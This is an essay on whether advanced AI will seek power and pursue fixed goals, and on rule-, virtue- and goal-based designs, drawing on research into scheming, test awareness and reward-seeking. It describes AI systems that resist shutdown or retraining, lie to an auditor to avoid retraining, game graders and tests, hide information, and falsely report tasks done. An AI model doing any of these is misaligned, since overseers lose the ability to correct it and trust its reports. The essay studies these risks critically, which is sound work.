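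A modest goal may not help. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can recount them in case it made a mistake, and then check the recount. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but if the machine has no other goal and checking has no downside, it will always have a use for more resources. He concludes that such a machine might cooperate with people only while that was the best way to achieve its goal, and then turn on them.

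The danger in this argument comes mainly from assuming that the machine values an outcome regardless of how it gets there. The count of digits is the same whether the machine bought or stole its computers. The child who loved chess had no such reason to cheat, because winning by cheating was worth little to the child. A machine whose utility function similarly gave little value to digits from stolen computers would still have a reason to want more computers, but not to steal them.

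### Training for success

Bostrom's argument doesn't explain why a real machine would have a final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever succeeds at a set of tasks. On hard tasks, success usually requires keeping track of the target, noticing obstacles and getting round them. A machine that does this reliably behaves as if it wanted things, just as a chess program behaves as if it wanted to win. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it matters for their argument whether the machine feels anything. They also argue that developers can't count on choosing what it will want. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't want as many as possible.

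This turns the slogan into a prediction that continued selection for winning will eventually produce something that tries to win. It is a better argument than one that simply assumes a goal, because it gives the goal a cause. The chess program supports it only within the game. The program will defend a bishop but do nothing to stop its opponent from pulling the plug, because nothing outside the board affected its results in training. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about machines trained on far more varied tasks, where outside obstacles do affect the results. Such a machine might keep one set of goals across all its tasks, or it might adopt a new aim for each task and then drop it. Selection for success seems compatible with either, but only the first gives the machine a reason to protect itself between tasks.

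### Fitting a utility function to anything

Another argument that AIs will become optimisers relies on money pumps. Other agents could drain the resources of an AI with inconsistent preferences, so a capable AI will make its preferences consistent and will then act as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro argued along these lines that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions.

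Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion predicts almost nothing. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole courses of events, as the man singing in the burning hotel showed. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Its behaviour is consistent, nobody can pump money out of it, and it won't resist being switched off. So knowing that an AI maximises *some* utility function doesn't let us infer that it would seek power.

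The economist Robin Hanson had raised the underlying problem ten years earlier, in a comment on *Optimization*. Yudkowsky replied that describing something as an optimiser is worthwhile only when guessing its preferences helps you predict what it will do. If a coin always lands heads, you learn nothing more by saying that it wants to. But you could predict that Deep Blue would win long before you could predict its moves.

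This is a good test, and some machines that look purposeful fail it. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that just follows a program to find anything blue and fire a laser at it. An observer might think its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world, and then see it fire at a hologram. The observer could revise the goal to "less blue in view, except for holograms", but the post compares this to overfitting, or drawing an ever more crooked curve through every point on a graph.

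But Yudkowsky's test has to be carried out on each machine, so it can't show in advance that advanced AI will pass. Shah thinks people may well build machines that pursue goals, because such machines would be useful to their owners. His objection therefore blocks the inference from consistency alone to power-seeking, but it doesn't weaken the argument from training.

The philosopher Adam Bales finds a fault at an earlier step in the shortcut. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), he concludes that an AI could avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility. Thornley's rule for people with incomplete preferences is one way to do this. Bostrom had similarly conceded that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent, and saves the effort of making them consistent.

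### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could outwit humanity assumes general intelligence, which would match and then exceed people's abilities in everything they use their minds for, including thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The claim that such an AI might care only about paperclips assumes a narrower intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal. They think that a machine with only the narrow skill might not be able to outwit us, and that one with general intelligence might not stick to paperclips.

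Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to reflect on a goal doesn't mean giving it up. He asks the reader to imagine being a superintelligent machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. It can read all of moral philosophy and consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead. But it will judge that proposal, like everything else, by how many paperclips would result, which will usually be very few.

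Häggström is right that the two senses are compatible. The president who poisoned his rival could no doubt have written a good essay on why murder is wrong. But the reply works only if the machine judges every new goal by its old one, and Müller and Cannon doubt that a generally intelligent agent would reason like that. People sometimes think about a goal and find that it looks hollow, as John Stuart Mill did with his reforms, without first asking whether giving it up would advance it. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, points out that Bostrom supposes an AI *could* have final goals that are stable and overwhelming. This is enough for the orthogonality thesis, which concerns possible machines. To predict what the machines we build will do, we need a further reason to think that their goals would be like that.

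### Whether power is useful for most goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to give the claim about convergence a mathematical basis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains their approach with a small map. An agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut down, and it can't undo the choice. The right-hand room has two places, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other before it can return to it. Shutdown is a single place that the agent never leaves.

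Suppose we know nothing about what the agent values, and give each of the five places a random value between 0 and 1. We then work out the best long-run average the agent could get from each choice:

- right-hand room: 0.67 on average
- left-hand room: 0.58
- shutdown: 0.50

No place is better than another in itself. The right-hand room ranks first because the agent can pick the better of two places from there, and shutdown ranks last because it leaves nothing to pick. Turner and colleagues define power as roughly this ability to get whatever one turns out to value, and they prove that keeping options open is best for most ways of assigning values.

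In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list, also supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random. Gallow found three biases. First, the agent tends to leave less to chance. If it can have one prize, another prize or a coin toss between them, the coin toss is never the best choice, because the agent could take the prize it prefers. Second, it tends to preserve its desires, as Bostrom said. Third, it tends to favour choices that give it more choices later. If one door leads to a single prize and another to a choice of two, each of the three prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the second door two times in three. Gallow found no bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

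Two times in three is a weak tendency, but the figure depends on how many outcomes each choice can lead to. If staying on leads to a thousand possible outcomes and shutdown to only one, an agent with random desires will choose to stay on a thousand times out of 1,001. Such comparisons are doubtful because they assume the agent's goals are random. The theorems describe what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but we usually know something. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and they would prefer an AI that lets itself be switched off.

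Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but questions how much it predicts. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a gold mine and a supercomputer both look like power, but an agent that calculates pi has much more use for the supercomputer. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is firmer if it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since it could then have both. If this is right, the argument is more informative about the very powerful agents Bostrom had in mind than about weak ones.

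Bostrom says that survival and resources would increase the chances of achieving a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the available accounts, which appeal to probability or to how well the world fits the goal, undermine the frightening conclusion. Whether an action promotes a goal does depend on what we compare it with. If trying to seize a power station would probably get a machine shut down, the attempt might still give it a better chance of reaching a trillion digits than doing nothing would, but a much worse chance than carrying on quietly.

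Most agents also have more than one goal. A woman who could double her salary by moving to another city may stay where she is because her friends live nearby. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation may similarly serve one of a machine's final goals without serving the whole set. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also criticises the picture of AI as a single-minded optimiser, and notes that AI systems learn from texts that express many different human goals and values. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they don't expect one simple goal either, and that a machine with fifty strange goals would have fifty uses for a power station. That reply is sound as long as none of those goals is to leave people in control of such resources.

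An AI could gain power without taking it from anyone. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), Bales asks what else would have to be true for an AI's gain in power to disempower people. Someone who learns a new language gains options at nobody's expense, but an army can hold a hill only if the opposing army doesn't. The worry about AI is mainly about power gained at others' expense, and the theorems about keeping options open don't distinguish between the two kinds.

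### Whether a rational agent may drop its goal

Gallow and Bostrom agree that agents have some tendency to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She spends the first day painting, and so takes the means to her goal, but doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half painted, but by then she no longer wants it blue. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

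Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI will abandon its goals. They claim only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational if rationality requires only that an agent take suitable means to its goals.

The obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first evening. She still wants the wall blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, yet she doesn't press the button. Southan and colleagues reply that the goal itself is an unusual sort of means. If she gives it up, she will no longer have the goal when she fails to achieve it.

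Broome's wide form of the means–end principle suggests that both sides are partly right. It lets Marian either take the means or give up the end. If leaving the button alone is her way of giving up the end, she does nothing irrational, like the coward who decided that she didn't want the Grail. But if she goes to bed still fully intending the wall to be blue and still refusing to press the button, her intentions conflict that evening, whatever she wants in the morning.

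Whether an optimiser keeps its goal depends on how it scores the future. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips or 50 cakes a day, and can change its goal tonight from paperclips to cakes. If it scores today and tomorrow in paperclips, keeping the goal is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and changing it is worth 10 + 0 = 10, so it keeps the goal. If it scores each day by the goal it will have that day, changing is worth 10 + 50 = 60, so it changes. Bostrom had the first kind of machine in mind. It would protect its goal because of how it chooses, whether or not it would be irrational to do otherwise. So the timing problem is a good objection to the claim that every intelligent agent will guard its goals, but a weak objection to the claim that a machine will do so if it judges the whole future by its present goal.

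Even a paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead, on terms that will mean more paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser therefore rewrites its goal.

The timing argument is harder to apply to survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the machine down early means it achieves less, and that this follows from the goal without any general theory of convergence. The machine still has its goal when someone goes to switch it off, so we can't argue that it no longer wants anything. But this holds only for goals that extend beyond shutdown. A machine whose only goal is to answer the current question loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards.

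## Whether AI systems pursue goals, and whether they should

The paperclip maximiser has a goal because a philosopher specified one in a thought experiment. Most AI systems that people use today are language models, which learn to predict text from many examples before developers train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers don't write a utility function into these models, but the models might still behave as though they had one, and since 2025 several groups of researchers have tried to find out whether they do.

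### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 descriptions of possible events, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave a model two events at a time and made it choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

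They then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers. Each event gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², because a model doesn't always answer the same way:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 2 and a bicycle has 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

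Such numbers predicted the other choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences, like those of the professor with three contracts, in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. A model that answered at random would have them in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

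This is good evidence that large models can rank outcomes, which is one of the assumptions of the goal-based account. But the method makes a ranking easy to find because it forces a choice between "A" and "B". The woman who preferred neither the egg nor the album would have had to choose too, and if her answers varied, she would have looked indifferent.

Ranking events is also different from acting on the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but they still often named something else, and the questions tested only what the models said they would do.

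Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, but also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences flipped. Omohundro would have predicted the second result, but Mazeika and colleagues add that it doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

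### How hard they try

A person can have clear preferences and do little about them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how far a model uses its abilities for the goal that someone gives it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about 10 per cent, so repeated measurements help. The researchers also tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task, and calculated how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy. Suppose two random blocks make 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm given its accuracy, and it builds 16.5 cm. It has gained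 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its accuracy allows.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most didn't use their abilities fully, and all took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

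The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about them. But a low score may not mean a weak tendency to pursue goals. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, in which case it would be giving up some height for brevity. These models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

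Newer tests still find gaps in how AI systems pursue goals. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents (models that act through software tools) to collect a set number of distinct items. The agents often stopped early, counted duplicates or declared the job finished when it wasn't. On one kind of task, standard agents never reached the required number, but agents with a separate system that tracked the remaining work did so 25 to 50 per cent of the time. Bostrom worried about the opposite failure, in which a machine would go on recounting its 32 paperclips for ever.

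An agent may act without knowing the goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes how an agent in a simulated house might put a book on the shelf because books usually go there, although the user wanted it on the desk. All five models in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes acted without first obtaining a goal they could interpret. Someone who watched only the successful runs would credit the models with more purpose than they had, as the observer did with the robot that fired at blue things.

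One remedy is to look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model finding its way across a grid. Researchers decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This is better evidence of a goal than the moves alone, though the model had been told where to go.

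### The wrong goal or no goal

When a model does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing a goal of its own or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its average squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They expect a model with a wrong goal to make errors like the first model's.

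The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each question or task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This could mean that hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

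Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally coherent or slightly less so. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, they learned to locate the bottom faster than they learned to keep moving toward it.

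Averaging many answers reduces variance. For the model that alternates between 7 and 13, averaging nine answers would reduce the variance from 9 to 1. But an agent that has already deleted a customer's files can't average that action with eight better ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

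The measure can't support much of that conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias counts as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever goes wrong, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. A share of error also doesn't measure how much harm the error does. An embezzler who makes many random arithmetic mistakes and steals once a year is mostly erratic by this measure, but his employer cares about the theft. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* similarly argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open.

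Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no real difference between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that where the two differ, a capable model's errors would come mostly from consistently pursuing the wrong thing. Their results are therefore a good reason to doubt that every failure comes from a hidden goal, but a much weaker reason to expect that powerful models won't have bad goals.

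### Working for the grade

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that training for success would produce something that tries to succeed. But training rewards whatever the grader approves of, so a model might learn to seek approval instead. According to *Scheming research*, a list of findings from the safety lab Apollo Research, a July 2026 paper found that reward-seeking increases when developers train their products with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Visible misbehaviour has been falling, and Apollo asks whether models are becoming better behaved or just better at doing what they think the grader wants.

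According to OpenAI, a model may correctly work out that it is in a safety test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. By the end of some training runs, models reasoned about such things so elaborately that researchers had trouble telling whether a model believed it was in a test.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo, in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, thinks current models mostly seek reward and aren't plotting towards a lasting goal. He adds that the two could look the same from outside, since a model with a lasting goal would also try to pass its tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations*, which tested the model before its release in 2025, found that how often it deceived people depended a good deal on the goal in its instructions, for instance on whether they called something its only goal. This suggests that much of what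 looks like a model's own goal comes from the user's prompt.

There are some signs of more lasting goals. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect the models that later training produces, and in some cases describe these successors as future versions of themselves. Such a model might try to protect its goals from being trained away, whether they were good or bad. This is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom described than anything in the block-stacking tests, because a model that cared only about its current task would have no reason to think about its successors. But occasional reasoning like this doesn't amount to a stable plan.

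### Honesty now and honesty later

If models could come to pursue goals but don't yet do so consistently, developers still have some choice about what to build. Peli Grietzer argues in The Gradient that rational people don't have final goals and rational AIs shouldn't either. On this view, AIs should promote honesty honestly and kindness kindly.

An AI built to maximise its lifetime honesty would have a reason to stop anyone who might retrain it to be less honest, and to deceive or overpower them if necessary. Grietzer also imagines an AI that finds that dealing with people forces it to trade one good quality off against another, so it kills them all and replaces them with beings who don't force such trade-offs. A flat rule such as "never lie" avoids these problems, but a clever AI could get round it by misleading people with true statements.

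Grietzer's alternative is the rule someone used to decide whether to sit with a sick uncle or train as a hospice volunteer. Applied to honesty, the rule adds how honest the present act is to how honest the agent can expect its later acts to be, with a minimum for the expected later honesty.

Suppose an AI has opened files without permission, and an auditor asks whether it has ever done so. The AI expects that if it admits this, the company will retrain it carelessly, and it will then give only 200,000 honest answers over the coming year. If it lies, it expects to keep its present values and give 1,000,000. An AI that cares only about maximising the number of honest answers it gives would lie, because it would lose one honest answer and gain 800,000.

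The limits stay the same as in the hospice example, 10 for the present act and 3 for the future. The future's value must level off as the number of honest answers, N, grows, so we can set it to 3 × N ÷ (N + 200,000).

| | Tells the truth | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty of this answer | 10 | 0 |
| Value of later honesty | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 11.5 | 2.5 |

The agent tells the truth, and would do so even if lying led to a billion honest answers, because the future can never add more than 3. Grietzer accepts that this loses some honesty in unusual cases like this one, but thinks we should be glad of it, because whatever a machine would lie and scheme to maximise is probably not the honesty we wanted.

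The limits determine how much dishonesty the agent will accept for the sake of the future. Suppose an evasive answer scores 8 now and 2.8 for the future, while the plain truth scores 10 and 0.3. The evasive answer has the higher total, 10.8 to 10.3. A developer who didn't want that would have to lower the future's limit or give evasion a lower score, and Grietzer's rule doesn't determine the right numbers. The rule also doesn't settle conflicts between virtues. An honest AI can refuse to tell a violent man where his wife is staying, but in some cases every honest option will be unkind. Grietzer leaves for later how the virtues fit together.

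Grietzer also thinks agents like this would be more stable. A government that wants as much democracy as possible might set up a secret police to find democracy's enemies, and increase their budget whenever they report finding one. The police could easily become the main threat to democracy. A government that promotes democracy only by democratic means would not create such a force. Similarly, if every part of an AI has to work honestly, no part can start out using deceit to promote honesty and end up serving itself.

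This is plausible for governments, but it is an open question whether training can produce such an AI. Grietzer suggests using a language model to score how honest each act is, rewarding high scores, and having human experts check that each new scorer understands honesty better than the last. For this to work, there must also be ways to become more capable without becoming less honest, just as a kind manager can learn to run a team better without turning ruthless. But Apollo's finding about reward-seeking applies here too, since a model rewarded for acts that a scorer rates as honest may learn only to look honest to the scorer.

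### Where mathematics stops

An AI that promotes mathematics only by doing mathematics might still seize people's computers, because it is hard to tell where doing mathematics stops. A human mathematician also picks up a pen, catches the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for new papers and then, as Grietzer puts it, harvest Earth for computing power.

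Grietzer replies that there are natural boundaries, and that they are clearer if we treat gathering resources as a separate "support practice" with its own standards. A couples' therapist, for example, helps a marriage without being part of it, and can do so well or badly. Separating the practices still doesn't protect outsiders. A therapist AI on Mars could treat its clients well while stripping the Earth to become a better therapist for them. Grietzer concludes that an AI must do everything, including gathering resources, kindly, honestly and respectfully.

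The AI mathematician refrains from harvesting the Earth because it is kind. Devotion to mathematics alone wouldn't stop it, and the design is only as safe as the AI's grasp of the virtues.

Another of Grietzer's examples shows when a practice does discourage the pursuit of power. Someone who wants to be a great actor could first become president of the United States, so that famous directors would want to work with him. Or he could start in a regional theatre, act well, and get invited to work with better and better directors. The second path gives him skill and a reputation that are of little use outside acting. If most practices offer a path like that, an agent loses little by avoiding general power. That seems true of acting, but less true of mathematics that needs enormous computers, because those computers are useful for almost anything.

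### Turning intelligence into virtue

One objection to giving a machine virtues instead of goals is that a virtue describes how someone behaves but gives the machine no general method for deciding what to do. A paperclip maximiser could use more intelligence to predict more accurately which actions lead to paperclips and choose the best one. It is less clear what a machine told only to be loyal should do with extra intelligence. Its makers could write instructions for each situation they thought a loyal friend might meet, such as what to do when the friend is ill or in debt, but the machine wouldn't know what to do in a situation they hadn't foreseen.

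Aristotle would have answered that virtue needs practical wisdom, which includes foreseeing consequences. An honest doctor, for example, has to predict whether a frightened patient will misunderstand a true statement. Grietzer's rule goes further by supplying the missing method, which is to search for the act with the highest total. A more intelligent agent can think of more options, predict their effects better and judge more precisely how honest each one is.

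Acting well can also be easier to specify than an outcome. Suppose an AI keeps the temperature log for a greenhouse and has written 25 degrees when the true figure was 20. An honest AI would correct the log, but one whose goal is for the log and the greenhouse to match can turn up the heating instead.

The rule does depend on a judge of honesty that works in new situations, and a more intelligent agent will be better at finding acts that the judge wrongly approves. A paperclip counter is harder to fool than such a judge. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that virtue can't guide a machine at all, but developers still face the difficult task of building the judge.

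### Telling whether it worked

*Aligning to Virtues*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a similar design on political grounds. An AI with a vision of the best outcome has a reason to gain power, which puts it in conflict with people who don't share the vision, or who share it but don't trust the AI. Fixed rules are safer but crude, since something harmless when one AI does it may be dangerous when a million do. An obedient AI will do terrible things for a terrible master, so people will fight over who controls it. Most of us would rather have politicians with integrity and kindness than politicians of any of these three kinds, and the post suggests we should want the same from AI.

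The post's main concession is that virtues give an AI more room to interpret what it should do, which makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded. It replies that this will be increasingly true of all AIs, so we may as well plan for it. That is a poor answer for a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model. Testers can repeatedly check whether a model follows "Never give out a customer's address", but checking "Be discreet" requires a judgement each time, and honest testers may disagree.

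Tests are becoming less reliable for every design, though, because models increasingly recognise them. Apollo reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had studied before. The post counts this awareness as an advantage, since a virtuous agent has to know who is asking and why. One commenter replied that developers sometimes need a model to believe a dangerous situation is real, because they don't yet know whether the model is virtuous.

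Another commenter argued that people agree only on the names of virtues. Duty could mean duty to the best person or the worst, and honour has led to killings in duels. This is a fair objection to any list that only names virtues, but it applies less to honesty, which people from very different traditions can often recognise in a particular case.

A consequentialist in the discussion asked whether anyone would want America's aviation authority run by an AI that was devoted to integrity but didn't think hard about consequences, since what matters is whether planes crash. Someone replied that a superintelligence concerned only with preventing crashes would destroy every plane and everyone able to build one. Each attacked a version of the other's view that few people hold. The consequentialist's better argument was that an AI committed to fair play may lose to one that isn't. Grietzer hopes such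 losses will normally be small, but they might not be against a ruthless rival.

The post also claims that a virtuous AI could keep its values even if someone tried to train it to do harm, so companies might safely let others modify their models. But an AI that resists bad retraining may also resist good retraining, which it would need if its developers had got its virtues wrong. Grietzer would treat openness to correction as a virtue too. An AI with that virtue would let its developers retrain it even when they were mistaken, just as the honest AI let the auditor's company retrain it.

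A reader of Grietzer's essay on Substack raised a more basic doubt about whether human virtues should come naturally to a machine. If a machine's excellence is optimising, the advice to promote excellence excellently just tells it to optimise. The reader added that imposing human virtues on it seems to break Grietzer's own rule against overriding a practice with an external theory. One possible reply is that language models learn from human writing, so human ideas of honesty aren't foreign to them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' values grow more alike, and they suspect that shared training text is the reason. But the values those models picked up included a willingness to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, so learning from people isn't enough to make a model good.

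### What developers ask for

Developers already mix these approaches. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the character and values it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules and explains its reasons, and a commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* called the constitution very much a virtue ethics document. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, and for now it gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

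These prohibitions limit Claude's actions without giving it goals. Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the prohibition doesn't require it to do whatever would prevent one. Anthropic adds that Claude should keep to a prohibition even if doing so means someone will later retrain it to break one. Grietzer's agent makes the same choice when it tells the auditor the truth, though Anthropic relies on an absolute rule and Grietzer on a limit on the value of the future.

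OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules and authority. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. OpenAI wants a model to pursue the goals these instructions give it, but not to adopt others as ends in themselves, including its own survival or gathering resources. The document also calls for honesty and care, and much of it describes how to use judgement where no rule settles the matter.

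There is some evidence that written principles can change a model's behaviour. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to read and reason about principles against scheming before they acted. The rate at which the models deliberately hid or distorted information that mattered to a task fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides it so well that he looks as law-abiding as an honest colleague and more successful.

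Nobody has trained one model on rules, another on virtues and a third on goals, and then compared how they behave when they think they aren't being checked, so developers are choosing between these designs largely on argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both present their documents as provisional. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its specification for models at most three months ahead and that Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways, but argues that these choices will still have a large influence on later, more powerful models.
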